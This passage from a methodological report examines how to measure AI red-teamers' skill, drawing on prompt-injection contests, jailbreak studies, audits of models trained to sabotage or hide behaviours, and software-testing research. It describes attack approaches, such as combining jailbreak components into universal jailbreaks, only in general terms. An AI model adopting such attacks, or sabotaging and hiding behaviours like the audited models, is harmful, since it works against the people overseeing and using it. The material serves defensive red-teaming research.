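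Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The sample is also too small to compare with other games. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that one researcher, working with an AI auditor, judged all five models correctly within two hours. Three of the models had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were harmless. The AI auditor flagged only one saboteur in its report, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts it had rated most worrying. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the better score doesn't show that the researcher was more skilled than Taylor's team.

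Planted failures therefore need difficulty estimates like any other task. Sheshadri and colleagues built a test bed with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a bias towards Russia's interests, each planted in four ways. They gave an AI investigator ten guesses about each model. Averaged over all the tools they tried, it identified 51.3% of the behaviours planted in the easiest way and 22.2% of those planted in the hardest. The behaviours were the same, so an organiser can't tell from a planted failure's description how hard it is to find.

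The order of difficulty also changed with the investigator's tools. With ordinary chat, it identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17. When it also had summaries from an automated auditing tool, it identified the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Giving each task a single difficulty rating may therefore be fair only when comparing people who use the same tools.

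Unlike an AI investigator, which can repeat a test indefinitely, a person can't retake it after learning the answer. Even for AI systems, repetition adds less evidence of skill than it seems to. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each of the 24 flawed models always agreed, so the researchers counted 23 successes out of 24, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Likewise, a red-teamer who finds the same planted failure in three sessions has passed only one test.

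A searcher may also score highly only because they knew what kind of flaw to expect. The same study tried a conventional checking script, which found all 24 flaws. The researchers attributed this to how they had built the script. A red-teamer who knows the organisers' habits has a similar advantage.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them may leave traces. The researchers did not remove the quirks that the original model already had. An investigator who reports one of those has found a real failure, but gets no credit if the scoring recognises only planted ones. Organisers can correct this by checking unexpected reports by hand.

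A test with planted failures can't show how a red-teamer would do on failures that nobody thought to plant. The 324 crowd workers in the 2022 study never tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models' training had included code. Anthropic's staff also found a successful type of role-play attack that does not appear in the workers' data. If the people planting the failures had also overlooked these two kinds of attack, the workers could have scored perfectly and still missed both.

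### Estimating what remains

The overlap between two red-teamers' findings gives some idea of how many failures neither has found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose that two red-teamers search the same target separately, with A finding 20 failures and B finding 15. Six are on both lists. B found six of A's 20, so B seems to find about 30% of what is there. If B's 15 findings are 30% of the total, the total is 50. In general,

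estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings.

Together the two found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, so an estimated 21 remain. The same figures give a rough measure of each person's skill. A found six of B's 15 failures, or 40%, and B found six of A's 20, or 30%. Unlike a success rate, this measure accounts for the failures a red-teamer missed, and it doesn't require anyone to plant failures beforehand.

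With so few shared findings, one mistake in deciding whether two reports describe the same weakness can change the estimate considerably. Five shared findings instead of six would put the total at 60, and seven would put it at about 43.

The estimate is also too low if some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a target has 100 failures, and each of two red-teamers has a 60% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each will find 12 easy failures and four hard ones, for a total of 16. They will share about 7.4, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 16 × 16 / 7.4, or about 35 failures in total. They have found about 25 between them, so they would conclude that ten remain, when the true number is about 75. They would also overestimate their own skill, because each would appear to have found 46% of the failures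 instead of 16%.

Sharing tips also makes the estimate too low, because it increases the overlap. If the two divide the work, the estimate will be too high. For example, if A looks for privacy failures and B for bad medical advice, they will share few findings. When two people search the whole target independently, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because it leaves out any failure that neither of them had a real chance of finding.

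### Time to first failure

A red-teamer may find only one serious failure, or none, in a well-defended target, so the time taken to find the first can be a better measure of skill than the number found. The organisers have to define the failure beforehand, for instance as a universal jailbreak that works on a fixed set of requests. Otherwise, the fastest red-teamer may be the one who settles for something trivial.

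Working time is hard to measure, and times measured in different ways are hard to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty in which outsiders tried to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters. The researchers had a record of every query, but not of the time people spent thinking or writing between queries. They divided the calendar into equal blocks and counted a red-teamer as working during any block that contained at least one query. Someone who sent queries at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:40 would be counted as working for half an hour if the blocks lasted 15 minutes, and for an hour if they lasted 60. The researchers chose the block length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey, but warned that people may have overstated their hours.

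Some red-teamers run out of time before they find a failure in the system, and leaving out their attempts makes the system look easier to break than it is. Suppose five red-teamers each have ten hours. Three succeed, after two, four and six hours, and the other two run out of time. The average for the three who succeeded is four hours, but this leaves out the 20 hours the other two spent. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the rate is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked, which is 3/32, or one success per 10.7 hours. Without that assumption, the organisers can still report that three of the five succeeded within six hours.

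A constant success rate is a reasonable first guess for a crowd. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each AI model rose roughly in line with attempts. But for several models, the rate increased somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a method that worked. An individual's progress is probably less even, with hours of failure followed by a run of successes.

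The calculation also underestimates the expected time to success if people stop because they are stuck. Someone who gives up after three hours with no ideas left would probably have been less likely than usual to succeed in the fourth, but the calculation treats them as if they had merely run out of time. Giving everyone the same fixed time limit avoids this problem, which is almost unavoidable in an open contest where people leave whenever they like.

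### Whether a score holds on a new target

A skill score is useful for hiring or training only if it predicts how the person will do next time. To check this, organisers can test a group of red-teamers on one target and then another, and correlate the two sets of scores.

Even if skill were perfectly stable, the correlation would be below 1 because luck affects each test. If red-teamers' true skills had a standard deviation of one point on the Rasch scale, and each person had about an even chance of succeeding at each task, two tests of 20 tasks would correlate at about 0.83, and two tests of five tasks at about 0.56. A weak correlation between short tests may therefore reflect the tests' length more than any instability in skill. The targets' variability adds to the luck. When Dziemian and colleagues re-sent successful attacks to the same AI models, many failed.

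A second target that is a newer AI model in the same setting would show whether a person's skill still works after an update, while one in a different setting would show how broad the skill is. There is some reason to expect it to be narrow. In the 2025 contest, only one strategy was among the three most successful against more than one type of agent (tool-using, coding or computer-operating). This is only indirect evidence about people, though, because a good red-teamer may be able to learn new strategies quickly.

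Researchers have seldom retested the same red-teamers on new targets. The 95% intervals in the 2022 study show how precisely Ganguli and colleagues measured each worker on those models, but not how well the worker would do on others. The closest evidence comes from competitive games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) examined the rating system best known from chess. Elo uses much the same formula as the Rasch model, with an opponent's skill in place of a task's difficulty. Its assumption that each player has one stable skill clearly failed in most of the games studied. The ratings still often predicted results better than more complicated systems, largely because most pairs of players had met only a few times. Red-team data are also sparse, so a single skill score may predict well enough even if it oversimplifies the person's abilities.

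Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest AI models. If enough people come back, researchers could compare their scores between rounds. If everyone's success rate fell, that would suggest that the targets had become harder, while a very different ranking would suggest that the first scores had been unreliable. However, the people who return may not be typical, since those who won nothing have less reason to try again.

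## How much red-teamers differ from one another

In both Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the 2025 prompt-injection contest, a small minority of participants produced most of the results. They also put in most of the effort, and differences in effort are large enough to explain most of the gap between people's totals. Skill is easier to see in experiments where everyone searches the same material for the same faults. People still differ a good deal in those experiments, and years of experience predict little of the difference.

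### A few people do most of the work

Roughly 50 crowd workers, 15% of the participants, wrote about 80% of the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. They averaged about 620 attacks each, while the others averaged 28. Some of the gap may reflect how much paid work each person wanted, since most workers could choose to do another set of conversations for an extra $7.50 to $9.50.

The contest, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, was more lopsided. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50, or 11% of participants, accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Because those shares match, the figures would look much the same if everyone had been equally skilled and the top 50 had made more attempts. The researchers nevertheless concluded that "a small number of skilled participants" had a disproportionate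 influence on the results.

Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of success, whoever makes it. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts will get about 50 successes, and someone who makes 20 will get about one. If ten people in a contest make 1,000 attempts each and 90 people make 20 each, the ten busiest will make 10,000 of the 11,800 attempts, or about 85%. They will also get about 85% of the successes, even though everyone is equally skilled.

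If skill had varied widely and had nothing to do with effort, successes would probably have been more concentrated than attempts, because a few people would have combined a high volume with a high success rate. In the real contest the two were about equally concentrated. If the same 50 people topped both lists, the averages were roughly as follows:

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
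| Successes per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Success rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |

These averages don't rule out some difference in skill. If the top 50 made 87% of the attempts and had 89% of the successes, their success rate would be about a fifth higher than everyone else's. The average for the 50 also hides any differences among them. And since participants chose their own targets, the most persistent may have spent more time on the hardest AI models. If so, an equal success rate would be a sign of greater skill.

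The success rate also depends partly on participants' judgement. They saw the agent's reply to each attempt before deciding whether to submit the attempt for scoring, so they got no credit for a success they failed to recognise and didn't submit. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attacks passed.

Effort and skill also affect each other. People who succeed early have more reason to continue, especially with $40,000 in prizes, and people who make thousands of attempts presumably learn from some of them. When participants decide how long to work, the results can't show whether skill or effort came first.

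### Telling skill from luck

Comparing success rates instead of totals accounts for how many attempts each person made, but the rates are unreliable for people who made few. If 100 equally skilled people each make 20 attempts, with a 5% chance of success per attempt, about 36 of them will have no successes. Seven or eight will have three or more, which makes them look at least three times as good as they are.

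Ganguli and colleagues came closer to isolating skill by calculating an adjusted score and 95% interval for each worker. They found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Scores for 324 people will vary somewhat by chance, though. If all the workers had been equally able and the researchers had estimated each score separately, about 16 of the intervals would still have missed the average. Their adjustment for small numbers of attempts reduces this problem, but the scores are still far more informative about the busiest workers than about the rest. Other things being equal, an estimate from 28 attacks has an interval nearly five times as wide as one from 620.

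The workers' own ratings of their success would have been a poor measure of skill. They rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Three reviewers then re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point ratings to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. A worker who graded generously could therefore easily look more skilled than one who graded strictly.

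When the researchers repeated the analysis to account for differences in the workers' ability, the study's main conclusions about which AI models were harder to attack stayed the same. An organiser who only wants to compare models can therefore use attackers of mixed ability, provided the organiser assigns them to models at random.

### Attacks that came from one person

The best evidence that individuals matter in the 2025 contest comes from a few unusually versatile attacks. Dziemian and colleagues searched for families of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Four of these families were each written entirely by a different person. The largest of the four, with 63 attacks, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine AI models. The other three worked in eight, seven and five scenarios. Nine people contributed to the fifth family, which worked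 in only three.

The four single-author families contained 98 attacks, about 1% of successes in the contest, but their influence may have been greater. Successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time broadly transferable templates appeared. Counting successes gives little credit for inventing such a template, because its first use counts the same as any other success.

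However, the researchers' search method made it likely that each family of attacks would have a single author. They grouped attacks by how similar the text was, and someone who adapts their own template will produce similar text. If two people had the same idea but worded it differently, their attacks would have been placed in separate families, or in none. The researchers add that participants may have used techniques they already knew. So the result shows that four people each had a widely reusable template, but it is weaker evidence that nobody else could have thought of those templates. It also can't show whether the same four would do as well in another contest.

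### A contest with two groups of scores

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest that seemed to divide red-teamers into two groups. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and the training company Hack The Box held it over ten days in September 2025. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which each planted security problem that a participant solves yields a token worth points. Its 11 tasks required participants to trick an AI system into revealing protected data or making a wrong decision. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all of them. The researchers call the distribution of skill "bimodal", meaning that scores clustered around two values, with an elite that solved everything and many others who solved very little.

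The division looks less dramatic in the published counts. Of the 217 participants, 124 solved ten or more tasks, and 73 of these solved the final task, which was by far the hardest. The other 51 must have solved every task except the last. Counting the 72 who solved everything, more than half of the participants had a perfect score on the first ten tasks. The 93 who solved fewer than ten still averaged about five each.

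Scores can bunch together like this even when skill varies smoothly. If most questions in an exam are easy, good and excellent pupils will both get nearly full marks, and the exam will show differences only among the weaker ones. This contest had ten tasks that a majority of participants could solve and one that separated the top half, so it can't show how much the 72 with perfect scores differed.

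The final task did reveal a large gap between contestants. Of the 124 who solved at least ten tasks, 59% solved the final one, compared with one of the other 93. Some of the gap reflects effort, because 47 of those 93 never opened the task, but only one of the 46 who opened it succeeded. The contest's records show who started a task more clearly than how hard they tried. The paper also uses "players" and "teams" interchangeably, so some scores may belong to groups.

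In the same contest, differences in when people started could easily be mistaken for differences in skill. Participants took a median of 13.6 hours from the start of the contest to solve their first task, and 68 of them took more than a day, but most of the slow ones had started late. The median time from first opening a task was about 19 minutes, and 158 of the 217 participants succeeded within an hour. Participants still differed by this measure, with the middle half taking between about 10 and 73 minutes.

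### When everyone faces the same task

Experiments in which software testers all search the same program for known faults avoid many of these problems. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) reported a "tremendous amount of variability" among 59 highly experienced professionals who tested one small program using seven methods.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports on 74 testers, of whom 42 were advanced students and 32 were professionals from NASA and a software contractor. Each tested three of four programs, which contained 34 faults in total, and used a different method for each program. In one method, testers read the code without running it. In another, they ran the program on inputs they chose from its specification, and in the third, on inputs they chose from its code.

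On average, testers found 50% of the faults in a program, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some found none and some found all of them. Part of this was luck, because each program had only between six and 12 faults. If every tester had had a 50% chance of finding every fault, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 18 points. The squares of independent sources of variation add up, so the rest comes to

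√(27² − 18²) ≈ 20 points.

Even this figure overstates how much people differ, because it also includes the effects of the program and the method. The professionals found 5.1 faults per program on average when they read the code, but 3.3 with the least effective method. Someone's score in a single session is therefore a poor guide to how good they are.

The testers who ran the programs chose inputs that made 68% of the faults visible, on average, and they noticed 70% of those visible faults. The share noticed ranged from none to all across individual testers. The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, on average, when they had found about 50%.

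The range in speed was wider still, from no faults per hour to 14, with an average of 1.8. Extremes like these are poor measures of talent. *Programmer variability* (Dickey, 1981) examined an experiment that had reported a ratio of 28 to 1 between the slowest and fastest programmers. The slowest took 170 hours, writing in machine language on a computer that processed jobs in batches, while the fastest took six hours, using a higher-level language on a computer that several people could use interactively. The ratio therefore reflected their tools as well as their ability. A ratio of best to worst also tends to grow as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally fast or slow.

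### Whether experience predicts results

Among Basili and Selby's 74 testers, years of professional experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found, so experience can account for about 5% of the variation (the correlation squared). The correlation with faults found per hour was higher, at 0.41, or about 17% of the variation. Experienced testers mainly worked faster. The time testers spent was unrelated to the number of faults they found.

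The first group of students found 4.1 of the nine faults in one of the programs, a text formatter, and the professionals found 4.2. The students averaged less than two years' experience and the professionals ten. The professionals did better on a program for handling lists, finding 5.2 of its seven faults to the students' 4.3. The two groups worked in different programming languages, so both comparisons are rough.

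The eight most expert professionals did find more faults, averaging 5.0 per program compared with 3.9 for junior professionals. But the researchers had assigned people to levels using their degrees and their managers' suggestions as well as their years of work. A manager who has watched someone test software for years may know things about their ability that the length of their career doesn't show.

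In a security study, 30 hired developers reviewed the code of a small web application with seven known weaknesses. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate here either. Developers who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how willing they were to report doubtful findings.

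Years of experience are at best a rough indication of what someone knows. There is little reason to expect them to predict more in red-teaming, where the targets are less well specified and change faster.

### Equal skill, different findings

Two people can be equally good at finding failures and still find different ones. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators watch the same four recordings of people using a system and list the problems they saw. Together they listed 93 problems. All four evaluators found 20% of these, while 46% appeared on only one person's list, so each evaluator must have found about half of the 93 on average.

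The evaluators agreed more about severe problems: 41% were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. An organisation relying on a single evaluator would still probably have missed some severe problems, even though the evidence was in the recordings.

A common measure of agreement between two evaluators is the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, by the user experience research company MeasuringU, cites work by Hertzum and Jacobsen in which this figure ranged from 5% to 65%. MeasuringU's later article *Is What You See What You Get?* puts it at about 17% when evaluators have little in common in their methods, tasks or users.

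Two equally skilled evaluators can have low agreement simply because each misses many of the problems. Suppose two people each find a random half of the problems in a product. On average, they will have a quarter of the problems in common and will find three quarters between them, so their agreement will be only 33%. If each found a random 29%, their agreement would be about 17%.

Chance does not fully explain the differences between evaluators, however. If each of Jacobsen and colleagues' four evaluators had found a random half of the problems, about 7% of the problems on the combined list would have been found by all four and about 27% by only one. Both actual figures were higher. Evidently, some problems were easy for everyone to see, while others were hard to see or caught only one evaluator's attention.

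Agreement also depends on how researchers match the reports. One evaluator may describe a confusing menu where another describes a user who got lost, and the researchers have to decide whether these are the same problem. Red-team organisers make the same kind of decision when they group prompts by weakness, and broader groups will make their red-teamers seem to agree more.

Choosing which problems to count can also raise agreement. Userfocus' *If I mentioned the ‘observer effect’ in usability testing* describes a later study in which agreement reached 70% to 78% on problems that at least two evaluators had rated critical. This figure excludes critical problems that only one evaluator found.

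Ranking red-teamers by number of findings doesn't show how many failures the team would miss without each of them. Suppose one red-teamer reports 20 failures, 18 of which colleagues also found, and another reports ten, only two of which colleagues also found. The team would have missed two failures without the first red-teamer and eight without the second. Neither is sure to repeat these results on another system, just as MeasuringU cautions that a usability evaluator who finds many problems in one product won't necessarily find many in the next.

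## What effective red-teamers know

Years of experience predict little about how many faults a software tester will find. One reason may be that two people can spend ten years learning different things. Someone testing a medical chatbot might know a lot about medicine, the chatbot and its filters, attacks that have worked on other models, or how worried patients describe their symptoms. Few people know all four well, so anyone hiring red-teamers has to decide which matters most for the job.

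### What testers use to recognise a failure

For *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012) recorded eight professionals testing their own companies' products, which were mature, specialised programs such as software for designing buildings. The testers designed each test as they went and thought aloud. They found 88 failures in 12 sessions, and the researchers classified each failure by the kind of knowledge the tester had mainly used to recognise it.

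| Main knowledge used | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product | 41 | Part of a model changed although the tester had not touched it |
| Software in general | 27 | The program crashed |
| The subject and the users | 20 | The program wrote instructions for steel-making machines to produce concrete parts |

These categories include two of the four kinds of knowledge without listing them separately. The researchers counted knowledge of past failures as product knowledge. For example, one tester saw the date 1 January 1970 in a report field that should have been empty, and recognised a fault that had appeared elsewhere in the same product. Knowledge of past failures is the study's closest equivalent to knowing past attacks.

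They grouped knowledge of users with knowledge of the subject. One tester noticed that a long report had its most important figures buried in the middle. The report contained no errors, and only someone who knew how customers read it would have objected. Another tester knew that customers sometimes had to upgrade the software halfway through a project, against the company's advice, so he or she opened an old file in the new version, and the failure was obvious. Knowing the users helped the first tester recognise a failure and helped the second know where to look for one.

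The failures that took subject or user knowledge to recognise were mostly easy to produce. Of these, 80% needed at most one condition to trigger them, compared with 46% of the failures that testers recognised through product knowledge. Nearly half of the subject and user failures were simply wrong results. Many chatbot failures are probably also easy to produce but hard to recognise. Anyone can ask about the dose of a drug, but seeing that the answer is dangerous takes some medical knowledge.

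Product knowledge and general knowledge also helped testers notice failures they were not looking for. Testers found 18 of the 88 failures outside the part of the program the session targeted, for example while preparing data. They recognised 11 of these from general knowledge, seven from product knowledge and none from knowledge of the subject or users.

The table doesn't establish which kinds of knowledge are more useful. Itkonen and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from eight people whose managers had picked them as good testers. One researcher did the main analysis alone. All eight testers worked for the companies that made the products, so they had more opportunity to use product knowledge than an outsider would. The study includes no testers who lacked one kind of knowledge, and it can't show which failures the eight overlooked.

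### Knowing the kind of target

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared three groups with different knowledge: 31 computer science students with no training in usability, 19 usability specialists, and 14 usability specialists who had also worked on telephone systems. They all read the same short transcript, in which a customer tries to move $1,000 between two bank accounts using a telephone keypad, and listed everything that would make the system hard to use.

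The complete list had 16 problems. Nielsen found that the second group of specialists owed much of its advantage to five of them, which had to do with using a telephone or with listening instead of reading. Averaging Nielsen's published figures separately for those five and the other 11 gives the last two rows of this table:

| Average share of problems found | Students | Usability specialists | Specialists in usability and telephone systems |
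|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The eight major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| The five telephone problems | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| The other 11 problems | 26% | 45% | 54% |

One of the five was the order of words in the menu. Callers heard "enter one for account information", so they had to remember the number before they knew whether they wanted that option. 11% of the ordinary usability specialists mentioned this, compared with 71% of those who knew telephone systems. Putting the number first does no harm on a screen, so experience with screens would not have helped specialists notice the problem.

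Nielsen chose the five problems because they showed the largest gaps between the two groups of specialists, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But each gap has a plausible explanation. Three of the problems were not on Nielsen's first list, and Nielsen added them only after reading what the evaluators had written.

Knowing a kind of target is different from knowing one product, since none of the evaluators needed to have used this bank's system. This is encouraging for red-teaming, where a model may be replaced within months. Some of what a red-teamer learns in a year of attacking AI agents that read email should still apply when the model inside them changes. But a red-teamer who has only tested chatbots may overlook failures specific to voice assistants.

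More than half of the students still found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered most serious, so a severe failure can be easy for a beginner to see. For example, 68% noticed that the system let the customer enter all the details of the transfer before announcing that the customer could not use the service.

### Knowing the subject

Nielsen's experiment required little knowledge of banking. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Galletta and colleagues that did test subject knowledge, by asking people to find errors in accounting spreadsheets. Experts in either accounting or spreadsheet software found more errors than novices, and people who were expert in both did far better than anyone else. If the same holds for AI, a doctor who learns how language models go wrong may be more useful to a team than medical or red-teaming knowledge alone would suggest.

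Subject experts may also find failures that matter more. In a study by Følstad, also cited by Itkonen and colleagues, people who worked in a product's field looked for usability problems in it. Developers classified their findings as more severe and gave them higher priority. The experts may have known which problems would do the most damage at work, but developers may also have deferred to their position.

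The AI tests run by Timm and colleagues in June and July 2026 show how much a red-teamer can judge without knowing the subject. They tested whether jailbreaks could get models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Five of their red-teamers, none chosen for subject expertise, labelled a sample of 600 replies by hand. For technical requests, they were told to count a reply as a success if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check its accuracy. They did not have to check it themselves. Two labellers who saw the same reply usually agreed (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they were judging whether the reply was detailed, and a wrong answer can be detailed too.

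For weapons, this rule overstates the danger when a reply contains confident nonsense. In medicine, law or engineering, confident nonsense is itself the failure, and a red-teamer with the same gap in knowledge can miss it. Suppose a chatbot gives a clear, polite and detailed answer about combining two drugs, and the combination is harmful. A red-teamer without medical training has no reason to report the answer, however good they are at attacking models. A clinician may see the mistake at once, without using any attack.

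Timm and colleagues had two subject experts independently rate each of 180 technical requests on whether it made scientific sense, whether an answer would do harm beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether someone could make the request sound innocent. The experts mostly agreed, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may be useful to both a manufacturer and an attacker. Subject experts can say what somebody could do with an answer, but whether the model should have given it is partly a policy question, on which they may have no special authority.

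Researchers studying AI red-teaming have given less attention to knowledge of users, and the examples from Itkonen and colleagues are still among the most concrete evidence that it helps. A nurse who has heard hundreds of patients describe chest pain knows how they might ask a chatbot about it, which medical textbooks don't cover. People may also have this knowledge because they belong to a group that a failure would affect.

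### Knowing the attacks

Hackers and software testers both look for security flaws, but hackers usually work from outside the company and often after the product's release. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) includes 25 interviews with members of the two groups, who described much the same process for finding flaws. They differed more in their security experience. Hackers had come across more kinds of flaw, so they had more ideas about what might be wrong with a program. However, interviews may miss parts of the work that people find hard to describe.

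Organisations can put some of this knowledge in a checklist. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Poon and colleagues in which experienced testers missed fewer of the cases a program needed to handle than inexperienced testers did. A checklist also reduced the number they missed. Experience made less difference when the program was more complex.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, directly tested whether knowledge of attacks helps. They asked 92 people to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, to write a believable fake news story. Participants had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers called those at 5 or below novices and the rest experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help design their attacks, making four groups of 23. Everyone could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time. People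 then graded the replies from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for a detailed answer.

The experts' best attempts scored 2 or 3 more often than the novices' did, and some novices never got past a refusal. The experts also had higher total scores, although a total depends on how long someone keeps trying. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the experts, and every such request failed. Twenty-one of the novices then made small changes to the request, and those versions failed too. So part of what the experts knew was which approaches would fail.

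Knowing the usual attacks also seems to have narrowed the experts' choices. Forty-one of them imitated published jailbreaks, often reusing the same phrases. The novices came up with some of the same strategies independently, but the researchers found the novices' attempts more varied. Several novices presented the request as a way to protect somebody from harm. The researchers had not seen this approach among the 448 jailbreaks they had collected online, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

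Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores. But with its sample size, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a modest benefit of a third of a standard deviation. It also used only one task, included few participants who rated themselves 8 or higher, and did not independently check what participants knew.

### Choosing among known attacks

Timm and colleagues separated knowledge of attacks from the rest of a red-teamer's skill. They collected 67 components of jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. Some carried the harmful request, and others disguised it or made a refusal less likely. A program combined components at random to make 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same components, choosing those that tended to work in practice. The researchers ran all 1,500 against several models and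 counted how many were universal jailbreaks in at least one of five fields, such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

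The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random attacks to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored them to any model or field. The expert relied on a small set of effective components, and the advantage came largely from leaving out components that made no difference or reduced the chance of success, which many of the random attacks included.

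However, the expert's attacks tended to work best where the random ones did. Across the two weaker models and five fields, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had exploited known weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds of weakness. The 385 successes against Grok 4.5 also shared many components, so they represent far fewer than 385 separate findings.

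The design made that conclusion likely, since the expert had to use the same components as the program. A red-teamer free to invent new ones might have found a different weakness. The expert also could not revise an attack after seeing the model's reply. The result therefore shows the value of knowing which existing techniques to combine, but it doesn't measure what a red-teamer gains by adapting to the target's replies. It also comes from only one expert, and another might have done much better or worse.

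The failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this kind of knowledge stops being useful once developers have defended against the known techniques. Zero successes in 500 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in 170, if the expert could have kept producing similar attacks indefinitely. But succeeding against such models will probably take more than remembering what worked on other models.

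### Knowing how to work with AI

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. Participants could use an AI assistant to solve the 17 tasks, which were ordinary security puzzles such as breaking a code or getting into a website. The AI was never the target, but the study is useful here because it separates knowledge of security, knowledge of AI and experience of contests.

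Experience of contests seems to have mattered least. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to no more than two earlier contests. Four of the ten were at their first, as were 17 of all 41 participants. Newcomers therefore made up about 40% of both groups, which is what we would expect if previous contests made no difference. By contrast, nine of the ten highest scorers claimed at least an intermediate knowledge of security, compared with only 19 of all 41 participants.

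People who reported high AI expertise tended to score higher, even if they knew little about security. Among those who reported low security expertise, 64% of people with high AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of people with low AI expertise solved one task or none. Only three people reported high security expertise but low AI expertise, and two of them solved at most one task.

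However, these figures are hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking participants how many security tasks they had previously solved with AI. Someone who had solved more than ten would count as an AI expert, but would also have had a lot of practice with security problems. The groups were also small, and all the information about expertise was self-reported.

The records of what people typed show that experienced users used deliberate techniques, such as taking the AI through a problem one step at a time, in 66% of cases, compared with 23% for inexperienced users. Experienced users succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, and inexperienced users in 27%. The person who wrote the contest's puzzles read six of the records and thought that the stronger participants also gave the AI better information. One strong team told the AI that a server seemed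 to be delaying its replies on purpose, while a lower-scoring team pasted in command output with much less explanation.

Red-teamers need some of the same knowledge, such as how a model uses earlier messages and when to start a new conversation. But someone could be very good at getting a cooperative model to solve a puzzle and still have no idea how to get a guarded one to break its rules.

### Personality, persistence and creativity

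In a survey by Merkel and Kanij, which Itkonen and colleagues cite, professional software testers said that individual traits strongly affected how well someone did the job, and that training courses and certificates in testing were unimportant. The survey records what testers believe, and they may be wrong about why they succeed. Itkonen and colleagues also cite a study that measured personality and found that extroverts might do better at exploratory testing. That finding is tentative and concerns software testing, so it is a poor reason to reject introverted candidates for red-teaming.

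The evidence on persistence is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that beginners who kept going after failures, and kept asking the AI to explain things, scored higher than other beginners. One participant had no experience in any of the contest's subjects but came second among people with that level of knowledge. Others persisted by repeatedly giving the AI the same task in the hope of a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for inexperienced users in general.

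Neither result proves that persistence caused the difference. People who are making progress have more reason to continue, and people are more likely to repeat a request when the task is hard. In the 2025 prompt-injection contest, the 50 most active participants had about the same success rate as everyone else, so persistence brought them more successes but didn't clearly improve each attempt. How a person uses the extra attempts probably matters more than a general willingness to continue.

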